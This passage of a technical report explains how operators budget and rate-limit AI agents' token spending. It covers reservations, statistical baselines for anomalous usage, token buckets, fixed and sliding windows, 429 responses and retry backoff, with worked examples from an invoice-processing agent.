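According to AWS, the estimate covers only the prompt, so a caller can still exceed the limit. Suppose a caller has used 45,000 of its 50,000 tokens for the minute and sends a prompt of 4,000. The gateway deducts those 4,000 tokens and forwards the request. If the model replies with 6,000 tokens, the caller's total reaches 55,000.

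Khan's program also reserves the cost of the longest reply the request allows, and refuses the call if the total doesn't fit within the budget. It stayed within a $0.02 cap in all 30 test runs. Five other set-ups, including two that tracked spending but checked it only after each call, exceeded the cap in all 30. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did equally well, so the programming language made no difference.

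When several sub-agents share a budget, the order in which they check it and record their spending is critical. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of $0.0006 and had each make one call that cost $0.00023. In the faulty version, each sub-agent checked the budget, waited for the model to reply and only then recorded what it had spent. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so all three made their calls and spent $0.00069 in total. This happened in all 30 runs.

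In the corrected version, a lock let only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money from it, as a single step. Each reservation was $0.00031, so only the first fitted. Spending stayed within the budget in all 30 runs, though only one of the three sub-agents got to work. After its call settled, enough money would have been left for one more, so a refused sub-agent could have run if it had waited and tried again.

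Khan set the model to answer almost identically every time, so the 30 runs are close to one demonstration repeated. The faulty version overspends whenever three calls together cost more than the budget and stays within it otherwise. Khan also wrote a version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or spends it twice. That version gave each of the three sub-agents a fixed third of the budget. Each share was $0.0002, less than one reservation, so none of them ran. When the total budget was $0.001, all three ran and stayed within it.

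Reserving too much ties up money, because nobody else can use the unspent part until it returns after a successful call. Khan's default estimator works from the length of the text in bytes and adds a safety margin. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the median was 2.51 times, so a minority of very high estimates pulled up the average. Khan calculates that a service running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each, or $500 of real spending, would have to set aside about $3,000.

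High estimates also stop work while money remains. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05, the program completed 22 tasks, refused 18, and spent $0.0404, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused. Some refusals were unavoidable because the 40 tasks would have cost an estimated $0.073 without a cap.

An estimator that learns from earlier calls brought the median reservation down to 2.11 times the cost. Counting with the provider's own method brought it down to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the cost, but delayed each call by roughly one to two seconds. That delay would hardly affect the invoice agent, which makes 80 calls an hour, but it would be too long for an agent that makes several calls a second.

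### Hidden reasoning and wrong usage reports

Models that reason before they answer are the hardest to budget for. Providers charge for the reasoning even when they don't return it, and Khan reports that it can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible reply. Khan's method assumes that limiting a reply's length also limits what the provider charges for, but Khan says this is not true of hidden reasoning. A reservation based on the visible reply can therefore be far too small. In Khan's tests with such models, a reservation large enough to be safe came to 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

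Khan recommends using the provider's setting to cap the reasoning in each call, then reserving enough to cover that maximum. With a cap of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million, this adds about 1.5 cents to each reservation. The provider's setting applies to one call at a time, so the agent's program still needs a total for the whole session.

Settling also depends on an accurate report from the provider. Khan found four bug reports about missing or wrong usage figures in one popular toolkit. If a program cancels a streamed reply partway through, the final figure may never arrive. Khan also simulated providers that under-reported usage. When they reported half the true amount, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their budget, by an average of 13.9 percent across the simulation. When they reported a fifth, every session exceeded its budget, by an average of 138 percent. Checking the running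 total against the real bill after every three calls cut the average overrun to 22.9 percent. That check requires a bill that updates within minutes. If billing data arrived hours late, the error would remain until the agent had finished.

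## How is an agent's normal consumption worked out?

Knowing that an agent used 800,000 tokens in the past hour doesn't help much unless the operator also knows what it normally uses. Most methods reduce the agent's past consumption to one typical figure, sometimes adding a second figure for how much it varies. The methods differ most in how they treat an unusual hour.

Suppose the invoice agent's history covers seven ordinary hours, in which it used 360, 380, 390, 400, 410, 430 and 450 thousand tokens. It then processes sixty invoices in the month-end hour and uses 2.4 million tokens. The operator has lifted the limits for that hour so that the work can finish, and the gateway records all the usage. Each method below gives one threshold without the month-end hour in the history and another with it.

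| Threshold | Seven ordinary hours | With the month-end hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five times the mean | 2.01 million | 3.26 million |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 494,000 | 2.77 million |
| Five times the median | 2.00 million | 2.03 million |
| Median plus 5.2 median absolute deviations | 504,000 | 535,000 |
| 95th percentile | 450,000 | 2.40 million |
| Five times an exponentially weighted average | 2.05 million | 4.54 million |

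### Mean and standard deviation

The mean, m, is the total divided by the number of hours. It is about 403,000 for the seven ordinary hours, and the month-end hour raises it to 652,500. Based on the ordinary hours alone, a breaker set at five times the mean would have tripped on the 84th call of the loop over the unreadable scan. With the month-end hour included, the loop could continue to its 109th call.

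A threshold set at a multiple of the mean doesn't account for how much the agent's consumption varies from hour to hour. The standard deviation measures this variation: s = √(Σ(x − m)²/(n − 1)), where x is the consumption in each hour, m is the mean and n is the number of hours. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. For the seven ordinary hours, s is 30,400, so the three-deviation threshold is 494,000 tokens. The loop would reach it in 13 minutes, less than half the time it needs to reach five times the mean, but any hour with thirteen invoices instead of ten would also trigger the alert.

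The rule assumes that consumption roughly follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve in which values far from the mean are very rare. One extreme hour breaks this assumption and also inflates s, because the formula squares each distance from the mean. The month-end hour raises s to 707,000.

A large outlier can also escape detection because it raises the standard deviation used to judge it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality-control engineers, show that no value in a sample of n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the sample's mean. A sample reaches this limit when n − 1 hours are identical and one is higher by ny. That hour raises the mean by y and makes the standard deviation y√n, so it lies (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, however large y is. With eight hours the limit is 2.475, and the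 month-end hour is 2.473 standard deviations from the mean. A rule that flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean can't flag any hour until the sample has at least eleven values.

Leaving the current hour out of the history used to judge it keeps that hour's unusual consumption from counting as normal. A sample rule in AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, a guide to Amazon's monitoring service, ends its 60-minute history one minute before the present. This excludes the minute being tested, but a loop that has already run for half an hour still fills about half of the history.

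### Median and median absolute deviation

The median is the middle value when the hourly figures are sorted by size, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of them. Making the highest figure ten times larger doesn't change it. For the invoice agent, the median moves from 400,000 to 405,000 when the month-end hour is added.

The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of each hour's distance from the median. The seven ordinary hours lie 40, 20, 10, 0, 10, 30 and 50 thousand tokens from their median, so the MAD is 20,000. Iglewicz and Hoaglin use the median and the MAD to calculate a modified score, 0.6745(x − median)/MAD, and flag values that score above 3.5. The constant 0.6745 puts the score on roughly the same scale as standard deviations when the data are normal. The month-end hour scores 54, even when the history includes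 it.

Both statistics remain reliable until about half the values are bad. An operator loses this protection by mixing methods, as the CloudWatch sample rule does by adding three standard deviations to a median. For the invoice agent's hours, that rule gives 491,000 before the month-end and about 2.5 million after it.

Resistance to outliers is a drawback when the outlier is legitimate. A threshold at five times the median barely moves after the first month-end, so the same work will trip the breaker a month later. The MAD rule is far stricter and would flag an hour with fourteen invoices. Iglewicz and Hoaglin offer it as a way to pick out values for a person to investigate, which requires much less evidence than halting an agent.

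Requiring a large multiple of the baseline as well as a high score can make the test less strict. *Token Spend Anomaly Detection for Always-On AI Agents* (2026), a practitioner's tutorial with sample code, flags a run only if its cost exceeds 1.8 times the baseline and is at least four MADs above it. The same rule works for hourly totals. With a baseline of 400,000 tokens and a MAD of 20,000, the score alone would set the threshold at 480,000 tokens, but the multiple raises it to 720,000, or eighteen invoices. For an erratic agent whose MAD is half its baseline, the score sets the higher threshold, at three times the baseline.

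### Percentiles and heavy tails

The seven ordinary hours are unusually consistent. Real agent traffic often has a heavy tail, meaning a few very large cases account for much of the total. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two weeks of traffic on a commercial agent platform, covering 11.69 million requests in 948,400 sessions. The median session made two requests, but one in twenty made at least 76 and one in a hundred made at least 250.

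The mean in that data is about 12 requests per session, six times the median. Five times the median is 10 requests, and five times the mean is about 62. Neither works well as a session limit, because both would interrupt every one of the largest 5 percent of sessions, which produced 56.1 percent of all requests. A busy agent's hourly total varies less because it adds up many sessions, but this helps little for an agent that handles a few large jobs a day.

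High percentiles describe the upper end of an agent's consumption directly. The 95th percentile, or P95, is the level that consumption did not exceed in 95 percent of past hours. Calculating it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does require plenty of data. With only seven or eight hours of data, P95 is the largest value, which is why one month-end hour moves it from 450,000 to 2.4 million. If the limit is P95 itself, an agent that works day and night will be interrupted in about eight hours of every week even if its behavior hasn't changed, so it is better to set the limit at some multiple of P95.

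Hong (2026), in *AgentLens*, objects that a historical percentile mixes different causes of high consumption. A high P95 may come from a toolkit that always uses a lot, a few demanding tasks, or a loop of failed retries during the recorded period. Only the first two belong in a baseline, but the percentile alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Hong makes this argument about memory and processor use on the host computer, but it applies equally to a percentile of token use calculated from history that hasn't been sorted by cause.

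Bai and colleagues found that the programming problems that used the most tokens on average also varied most from run to run. A band of fixed width around the mean is therefore too narrow for large jobs and too wide for small ones. Using the logarithm of consumption helps, because equal distances on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios.

### Exponentially weighted averages

All the statistics so far give last week's hours the same weight as this morning's. An exponentially weighted average favours recent hours. After each hour, the gateway updates the baseline B with the new consumption x:

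new B = λx + (1 − λ) × old B

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. According to lecture notes from Montana State University, a λ near 1 puts almost all the weight on the current observation, while a λ near 0 spreads small weights over almost the whole past. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, part of a statistics program's manual, states that in the long run, λ = 2/(w + 1) produces the same control limits as a plain moving average over w periods. The tutorial's code uses λ = 0.25, which corresponds to seven periods.

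The method stores only one number per agent and adapts to a changing workload automatically, but it is the most easily disturbed method in the table. If the gateway starts from the first of the seven hours and updates in order, the month-end hour raises the baseline from 410,000 to 908,000, because a quarter of the 2.4 million enters the average. The effect fades by a quarter with each ordinary hour, so the baseline is back to about 451,000 after eight. In the meantime, a runaway loop can consume more before it is caught than under any other method in the table.

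### Daily and weekly cycles

A single baseline also doesn't account for the time of day. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6 percent of their daytime level. If an agent followed this pattern, with day and night each lasting twelve hours, its average use would be 58.8 percent of its daytime level. A breaker set at five times that average would trip at 2.9 times normal use during the day, but only at 16.7 times normal use at night, when fewer people are watching.

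Some agents do not need a model of these cycles. Zheng and colleagues found that tasks started by people followed the working day, while tasks started automatically were spread more evenly around the clock.

For agents whose consumption follows a daily or weekly pattern, the standard approach splits consumption into a trend, the repeating pattern, and a remainder. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal, 2017) describes a version developed for Twitter's servers. It removes the trend and the repeating pattern, then applies the median and median absolute deviation (MAD) to the remainder, so a busy Monday morning counts as unusual only if it is busier than Monday mornings normally are. CloudWatch's model also accounts for trends and hourly, daily and weekly patterns, and produces a band of expected values whose width the operator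 sets.

The weakness of these models is that they need a lot of history. Two weeks of data contain only two examples of each of the week's 168 hours. CloudWatch trains on at most two weeks, and AWS acknowledges that CloudWatch can't model one-time events such as Black Friday. The invoice agent's month-end rush does recur, but two weeks of data contain at most one, so the model can't learn the pattern. Even a separate baseline for month-ends would gain only one new example a month.

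### How much history to use

In its guidance on agent costs, AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds, because detectors with too little history raise so many false alarms that people stop trusting them. CloudWatch's model uses no more than two weeks of data, but a longer history can still help an operator who sets thresholds by hand as multiples of normal consumption. AWS suggests starting with five times the session average for tokens spent in reasoning loops, three times the baseline rate for tool calls and twice the historical average for the cost of work shared among several agents. AWS doesn't explain in the guidance how it chose these figures.

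A longer history reduces the effect of unusual hours. Eight hours is far too short for a real baseline, and it exaggerates the effect of one month-end. If the invoice agent had two weeks of similar hours, 336 in all, a single month-end hour would raise a threshold of five times the mean only from 2.01 to 2.04 million. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would still rise by about half, from 494,000 to 748,000, because the standard deviation is more sensitive to unusual hours.

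The number of runs matters as well as the number of days. An agent that runs every half hour completes 672 runs in two weeks, while one that prepares a monthly report may complete none. Most scheduled jobs seem to run often. Zheng and colleagues found that 88.3 percent of recurring automated tasks belonged to groups that typically ran at least every thirty minutes.

Switching an agent to another model can also make its old consumption data misleading. When Bai and colleagues gave several models the same programming problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on problems they all solved and on problems none of them solved, so the difference came more from the models than from the problems. An operator who switches models should therefore start a new history, even if the agent's name and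 duties stay the same.

### Comparing like with like

A baseline is more useful when it covers one kind of work. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections, because an agent that writes code behaves very differently from one that looks up documents. A single agent's behavior can also vary with the type of task. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median request in a task started by a person carried 52,000 tokens of input, against 27,400 in a task started automatically. The tutorial on token spending uses a separate baseline for each type of workflow, so a nightly test run doesn't share one with live customer conversations.

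Sorting tasks by how hard they look is less reliable. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a human programmer, and found that 6.7 percent of the problems rated at under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models also predicted their own consumption poorly. Their predictions were consistently too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the real figures.

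Dividing consumption by the amount of work done often helps more than using a better statistic. The tutorial recommends alerts based on cost per run, because total daily cost rises with growth as well as waste. The invoice agent normally uses 40,000 tokens per invoice. At month-end it uses six times its usual number of tokens per hour, but still 40,000 per invoice, so a limit of 200,000 tokens per invoice allows all sixty. The loop over the unreadable scan exceeds that limit on its 23rd call, less than eight minutes after it starts. An hourly limit would still be necessary, because a thief could split the stolen usage into many small requests, and a faulty scheduler could submit the same invoice a thousand times.

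A baseline can also account for how far a run has progressed. Prompts lengthen as an agent works, so a normal late step can look excessive beside the average of all steps. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts an agent's total token use while it works. It compares its errors with those of a simple predictor that returns the median of past runs with the same benchmark and model, at the same point in the task. Even without a forecasting model, an operator could compare an agent's tenth step only with other tenth steps.

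### Agents with no history

CloudWatch can start monitoring a new agent with less than two weeks of data, but according to AWS's *Create Anomaly Detection Alarm*, the band of expected values can take up to three hours to appear and the model up to two weeks to train. Until the model is trained, the operator can rely on a fixed limit and use the early baseline only for alerts. A rough fixed limit is often easy to calculate. For example, if the operator expects ten invoices an hour and a few test invoices used 40,000 tokens each, the provisional baseline is 400,000 tokens an hour.

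Similar agents provide another starting point. For a company that already runs invoice agents in several offices, the median of their baselines is a reasonable first guess for the next one. As the new agent builds up its own record, the operator can shift the weight from the group to the individual:

baseline = (n × own average + k × group median)/(n + k)

n is the number of hours the new agent has worked, and k is the number of hours of evidence the group median counts as. Suppose k is 24, the group median is 400,000 and a new agent in a small office averages 100,000. Its baseline is 325,000 after eight hours and 175,000 after seventy-two.

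The comparison depends on choosing the right group. Hong ran ten toolkits for building agents on the same eleven programming tasks. Toolkit explained 53 percent of the variation in peak memory, while task explained only 4 percent. Toolkit also explained about 25 percent of the variation in processor time, but Hong did not analyze tokens in the same way. Together with the large differences Bai and colleagues found between models, these results suggest that agents in a good comparison group share a toolkit and a model as well as a job description.

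Comparing an agent with similar agents is still useful once it has a history of its own. If one invoice agent triples its consumption while the others stay level, the cause probably lies with that agent. If they all triple together, the cause may be a busy day or a bad software update that reached them all. A limit based only on the group's current average would rise in either case, so it could fail to catch the bad update.

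### Bad periods that become normal

Every baseline that updates itself will eventually include a lasting problem as part of normal consumption. If the baseline is a median over the last two weeks, and a runaway agent or a thief is active around the clock, their consumption makes up more than half of the data after seven days, and the median jumps to the new level. After fourteen days, no data from before the problem remain. The thief who used METR's key for three weeks would still have been active a week after that point.

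Operators can limit this by excluding known bad periods from the history. CloudWatch accepts a list of time ranges to ignore, which AWS suggests using for unusual events such as software deployments. This works for a loop that the breaker caught, but not for a theft that nobody has noticed.

Automatic filters remove extreme values without anyone having to spot them, but they can't distinguish legitimate values from the rest. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* describes three strengths of filtering for CloudWatch's training data and warns that the strictest can suppress legitimate spikes. A gentler option is to keep the extreme hour but cap the value recorded in the history. If the gateway caps each hour at twice the current baseline, the month-end hour counts as about 800,000 tokens, and five times the mean rises to 2.26 million instead of 3.26 million.

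Gradual growth is harder to filter because no single hour stands out. If the gateway updates an exponentially weighted baseline once a day and an agent's consumption grows by a fraction g every day, the multiple, measured against the previous day's baseline, settles at 1 + g/λ. With λ = 0.25 and growth of 20 percent a day, it settles at 1.8, below the invoice agent's throttle at twice the baseline. Neither the throttle nor the breaker would ever trip, but after thirty days the agent would be using 237 times its starting amount, or about 2.3 billion tokens a day.

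A frozen baseline would catch this. The operator calculates it from a reviewed period and changes it only after another review. With the same growth, the throttle would start on the fourth day and the breaker would trip on the ninth. But legitimate growth triggers the same controls, so when an agent takes on more customers or longer tasks, someone has to approve a new baseline.

CloudWatch's model can adapt to lasting changes at a fast, normal or slow speed. AWS notes that faster adaptation makes the model more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. An operator could also limit how fast the baseline rises, for example to 10 percent a week. This gives people more time to notice a problem, but a baseline that rose 10 percent every week would still reach about 142 times its starting level after a year.

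Only an absolute ceiling stops this kind of growth without a person having to notice it. AWS also recommends monitoring each agent's bill separately, because a slow rise that is invisible in hourly measurements may show up there.

### Baselines near zero

Thresholds set as a multiple of typical consumption don't work for agents that are usually idle. An agent that wakes up once a day has a median hourly consumption of zero, so a threshold of five times the median is also zero. Its MAD is zero too, because more than half its hours are identical, so calculating the modified score would mean dividing by zero. Using the mean doesn't solve the problem. If the agent makes one 4,800-token call a day, its hourly mean is 200 tokens, and that ordinary call is 24 times the baseline.

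Idle periods are common. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed a day of activity from three agent applications, including a coding agent with 35,037 sessions and a question-answering agent with 141,376, and found that sessions spent far more time idle than executing. The problem is therefore worse when consumption is counted by the minute than when it is counted by the day or by the task.

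The tutorial's code replaces a zero MAD with $0.0001 to avoid dividing by zero, but the alert still doesn't work. If past runs cost nothing, the code flags a new run that costs $0.0005, because that is five MADs above the baseline.

A sensible minimum has to be large enough for the agent to do some useful work. An operator can combine one with an absolute ceiling in a single rule:

threshold = the smaller of C and the larger of F and k × baseline

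F is the minimum threshold, C is the ceiling and k is the multiple. For the invoice agent, F might be 200,000 tokens an hour, enough for five invoices, and C might be 3 million, enough for the month-end. With k = 5 and a baseline of 400,000, the threshold is 2 million, so neither bound applies. If the agent moves to an office where it is usually idle, the minimum lets it handle an occasional invoice without tripping the breaker. If the month-end hour pushes a weighted average up to 908,000, the ceiling keeps the threshold at 3 million instead of 4.54 million.

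The minimum also lets a thief use a small number of tokens through every idle account. A thief with the credentials of 500 such agents could use 100 million tokens an hour without exceeding any agent's threshold, so the operator needs a limit on the group's combined consumption too.

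## How does infrastructure slow an agent down?

Once an operator has chosen a threshold, the gateway must enforce it while the agent works. It can use a token bucket or count what the agent consumes in a window of time. With either method, the result depends partly on how the agent's program reacts when the gateway refuses a request.

### The token bucket

A token bucket holds credits for one agent, and has a capacity, B, and a refill rate, r. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) describes a version in which the bucket starts full. When the agent sends a request, the gateway takes three steps:

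1. It multiplies r by the time since the last refill and adds that many credits, up to a total of B.
2. It works out the cost of the request in credits, which can be higher for more expensive actions.
3. If the bucket holds enough credits, it subtracts the cost and forwards the request. Otherwise it refuses the request.

In any period of length t, the agent can spend at most B + r·t credits, because the bucket holds at most B at the start and gains at most r·t during the period.

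Suppose the invoice agent uses one credit per token, and its bucket holds up to 400,000 credits and refills at 800,000 an hour. The agent can then use at most 1.2 million tokens in an hour, three times its baseline. Over a day it can use at most 19.6 million, slightly more than twice its normal 9.6 million. The bucket's capacity matters most for short bursts, because over longer periods nearly all the credits come from the refill.

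If the bucket is full when the agent starts looping over the unreadable scan at 14:00, the first 42 calls go through without delay. The 43rd needs 24,250 credits, but the bucket has only about 17,600. Some gateways delay such a request instead of refusing it, in which case the call would wait 30 seconds. After that, a call goes through about every two minutes, and less often as the prompts grow. By 15:00 the agent has made 63 calls and used 1.18 million tokens, compared with 8.6 million with no control.

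That is also less than the 2 million at which the circuit breaker in the earlier example trips, so the bucket would keep the loop from tripping the breaker. The loop could go on using up to 800,000 tokens an hour until somebody noticed. An operator who combines the two controls therefore needs a breaker that also reacts to prolonged throttling.

The month-end work is disrupted less than it was under the breaker. Sixty invoices need 2.4 million tokens, which a full bucket can supply in two and a half hours, so the work finishes late but doesn't stop.

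Different settings can give the same hourly maximum. With a capacity of 800,000 and a refill of 400,000 an hour, the agent could still use 1.2 million tokens in an hour, but only 10.4 million in a day. But a thief could take 800,000 at once, and if the agent's normal work grew even slightly, the bucket would eventually empty. The capacity must also be at least as large as the biggest legitimate request, because a request that needs more credits than the bucket can hold will never go through.

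*QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) proposes sharing scarce computing power by giving each agent its own bucket of credits. A full bucket stops gaining credits, and each agent does best by using its remaining quota. That makes sense for hardware that would otherwise stand idle, but a company that pays for every token would prefer its agents to leave credits unspent.

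Model providers use buckets too. Anthropic refills each customer's capacity continuously and warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. An agent that starts ten sub-agents at once could therefore have some of their requests refused, even if it had made no other requests that minute.

### Fixed and sliding windows

A fixed window is simpler. The gateway counts consumption from the start of each minute or hour, refuses requests once the count reaches the limit, and resets the count when the next window begins. Its weakness is that it allows bursts around the reset. Appwrite, a company that makes tools for building applications, gives the example of a limit of 100 requests a minute. A program can send 100 requests at the end of one minute and 100 more at the start of the next, so 200 arrive within a couple of seconds without breaking the rule.

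If the invoice agent had a fixed limit of 1.2 million tokens an hour, a thief could use 2.4 million in the two minutes around 15:00. The token bucket has the same hourly maximum but would allow only about 427,000 in those two minutes.

The reset can also let an ordinary loop use more tokens before it is throttled. The gateway in the earlier example counts tokens by the clock hour and throttles at 800,000. Suppose the agent is idle until the scan arrives at 14:45. The loop uses over 600,000 tokens before the count resets to zero at 15:00, so the throttle doesn't start until 15:08. By then the loop has used more than 1.4 million tokens in 24 minutes.

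A sliding window avoids this by counting usage over the hour before each request. The exact method records the time and size of every request and adds up those from the past hour. Desgats explains in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* that Cloudflare found this took too much memory and processing. Cloudflare also rejected a method similar to the token bucket, partly because customers would have had to set both an average rate and a burst size.

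The gateway estimates a visitor's recent requests from only two counts, one for the current window and one for the previous window. It assumes that requests in the previous window arrived evenly, and includes the share that falls within the period it is looking back over. In Desgats's example, the limit is 50 requests a minute. A visitor made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The last 60 seconds include three-quarters of the previous minute, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, and the next request would exceed the limit.

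The loop began at 14:45, and with this method the gateway would have throttled it at 15:02, after about 830,000 tokens. Cloudflare tested the approximation on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, and it wrongly allowed or limited only 0.003 percent of the requests.

Agents are harder to limit this way than web visitors because they work in bursts. If an agent used its whole 800,000 tokens at 14:59, then by 15:30 the method would treat half of them as more than an hour old and allow another 400,000. The agent could then use 1.2 million tokens in 31 minutes, 50% more than the hourly limit.

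Kong, a gateway maker, recommends sliding windows in its documentation, *Rate limiting window types*, and makes them the default. Appwrite considers fixed windows good enough as a rough safety net against runaway scripts. Fixed windows are reasonable when the operator can tolerate losing twice the limit, since a burst at the window boundary can't exceed that.

### Limits that follow the baseline or the load

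Any of these limits can change with the agent's baseline. The operator can set the capacity of the invoice agent's bucket to one hour of baseline consumption, and its refill rate to twice the baseline, instead of fixing the capacity at 400,000 credits. The gateway recalculates both when it updates the baseline. If an agent is usually idle, its capacity needs a minimum, like the thresholds discussed earlier.

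Anthropic applies something similar to whole organizations. Its "ramp limit" for a model is the customer's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed step. As usage grows, the limit rises by up to one step a minute until it reaches the customer's ordinary rate limit, and it falls after a period of low usage. It never drops below a starting amount, so a customer who has not used the model lately can still start using it.

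OpenAI also refuses requests from customers whose traffic grows too quickly, even if they are within their other limits. Its rule of thumb is that customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute should increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes, which still allows it to grow fivefold in an hour. Limits on growth catch sudden jumps, such as when a thief starts using a stolen key heavily, but a thief who increases use gradually can still reach the ordinary limit.

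A limit can also depend on how busy the system is. For services that several customers, or "tenants", share, AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP02 Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling* recommends letting tenants exceed their ordinary limits when load is low and enforcing those limits strictly when load is high. It advises against fixed limits because they waste capacity in quiet periods or fail to protect other tenants in busy ones.

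The argument for loosening limits when capacity is idle depends on who owns the capacity. Unused time on a company's own servers is lost, so an agent may as well use it. A token from an outside provider usually costs the same at 3 a.m. as at noon, and loosening the limit at night gives a runaway agent more room when fewer people are watching. The operator can loosen the limit on the company's own servers and keep the limit on outside spending fixed.

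AWS also advises separate limits on requests, model calls, memory and tools, because long-running operations can get around a limit on requests alone.

### What the agent receives

A throttled agent usually receives error 429. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), the standard that defines this error, recommends that the response explain the condition and allows it to include a "Retry-After" value for how long to wait. The standard doesn't specify how servers should identify users or count requests. A server under attack can drop connections instead of sending the error, since answering every request also uses resources.

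A program that knows how much of its limit remains can slow down before it is refused. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft web standard, proposes a common way for servers to report the remaining limit with each response. It also defines a separate refusal for abnormal usage, meaning a pattern of requests that suggests a mistake or an attack. A gateway could send that refusal when an agent exceeds a multiple of its baseline, so the program knows that waiting may not be enough. The draft has units for requests, bytes and simultaneous requests, but not for the tokens that models read and write. Anthropic reports remaining tokens in its own format.

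The same error number can have different causes. Anthropic returns a 429 when a customer exceeds a rate limit or reaches the monthly spending cap for its account tier. In the second case, the response never includes a waiting time, and every retry fails until the next month unless the customer gets a higher cap. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* tells developers to read the detailed error code first, because retrying can't fix an empty balance.

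*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out how the program that runs an agent's loop should respond to a rate limit. If the wait is a minute or less, the program waits and retries a limited number of times. If the wait is longer, it switches to another model or stops. If the account has used up its plan, the program doesn't retry but moves to another account, then to a backup, and stops if it has neither. Switching accounts keeps legitimate work going, but it can defeat a limit on the agent unless the operator counts usage across all the agent's accounts.

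A rate-limit refusal sometimes reaches the model as text returned by a tool, and its wording then strongly affects whether the agent recovers. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested two versions of a rate-limit message on five OpenAI models in 24 scenarios. When the message contained the advice "Wait before retrying", the agents recovered in only 6 percent of trials and usually gave up without calling the tool again. When it contained an instruction to wait a few seconds and the name of the tool to call again, they recovered in 88 percent. The clearer message raised average use from 3,098 tokens to 5,409, largely because the agents continued the task.

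### Retries that make things worse

Retrying a refused request too often adds to the traffic that caused the refusal. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests toward the per-minute limit, so an agent that keeps resending one can prolong its own throttling. Requests multiply when several layers of software retry independently. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives the example of five layers that each try three times, which puts 3⁵ = 243 times the normal load on the database at the bottom. An agent can easily have three such layers: its own program, the provider's software library and a gateway. With three tries each, one refused model call could become 27. To avoid this, Amazon generally retries in only one layer.

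The standard remedy is exponential backoff, in which the program waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, four and eight. By itself this doesn't help much if many agents fail together. Suppose a provider accepts ten requests a second and fifty agents each send one at the same instant. Ten succeed, and the other forty retry together one second later. Ten more succeed, and the remaining thirty retry together two seconds after that. The last ten succeed after 15 seconds, and by then the agents have sent 150 requests to complete fifty calls. If the fifty requests had been evenly spaced, they would have taken about five seconds.

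Adding a random amount of time, known as jitter, to each wait breaks up these groups. OpenAI advises developers to treat the Retry-After value as a minimum and add a small random delay to it. They should also limit the number of retries and the total time spent retrying, and postpone the request if the stated wait is longer than the program allows.

Brooker (2022) notes that, in computer systems generally, backoff helps with short overloads but is valuable in the long term only if it reduces total work. Waiting spreads out the invoice agent's month-end rush, but the invoices still need the same number of tokens. A runaway loop that waits between attempts will also continue unless the program eventually stops retrying.

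Amazon limits retries with another token bucket, which runs inside the calling program. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, each retry uses up credits, and successful requests replenish them. This stops a program from endlessly retrying requests that a service keeps rejecting, but it does little about a runaway loop whose calls succeed, because those calls keep refilling the bucket.

A program can also adjust its normal request rate. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) gives each program its own bucket, which refills more slowly after a refusal and faster after a success. All these methods depend on the program's cooperation, so the gateway still has to enforce its own limit.

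### HiveMind: scheduling agents that share a limit

Programs that back off separately still have no information about what the others are doing. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that coordinates them. The researchers built it after running eleven programming agents at once through a single Anthropic API key. Three agents failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers believe all eleven would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

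HiveMind limits how many requests can be in progress at once. While the average response time stays at or below a target, it raises the limit by 0.5 at each update. When responses become too slow or a request fails, it halves the limit. If an error cuts the limit from 5 to 2.5, HiveMind needs five good updates to restore it. The rule comes from the way computers share internet connections. Raising the limit slowly and cutting it quickly makes sense because too high a limit can cause failures for every agent, while an empty slot wastes only a little time.

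HiveMind also retries failed requests on the agents' behalf, with growing, partly random waits:

wait = the smaller of M and b × 2ᵏ + a random amount between 0 and b

Here k is the attempt number, b is the base wait and M is the longest wait allowed. Once b × 2ᵏ reaches M, every agent waits exactly M, so the waits are no longer random. Adding the random amount after applying the maximum would fix this. The flaw matters less in HiveMind because retries also have to queue for a free slot.

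Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind on a simulated provider with simulated agents, in seven scenarios with 5 to 50 agents. Some scenarios added random errors or sudden delays. In the five-agent scenario, no agents failed with or without HiveMind. In the other six, 73 to 100 percent of agents failed without HiveMind and 0 to 18 percent failed with it. With HiveMind, 48 to 100 percent fewer tokens were wasted on agents that later failed.

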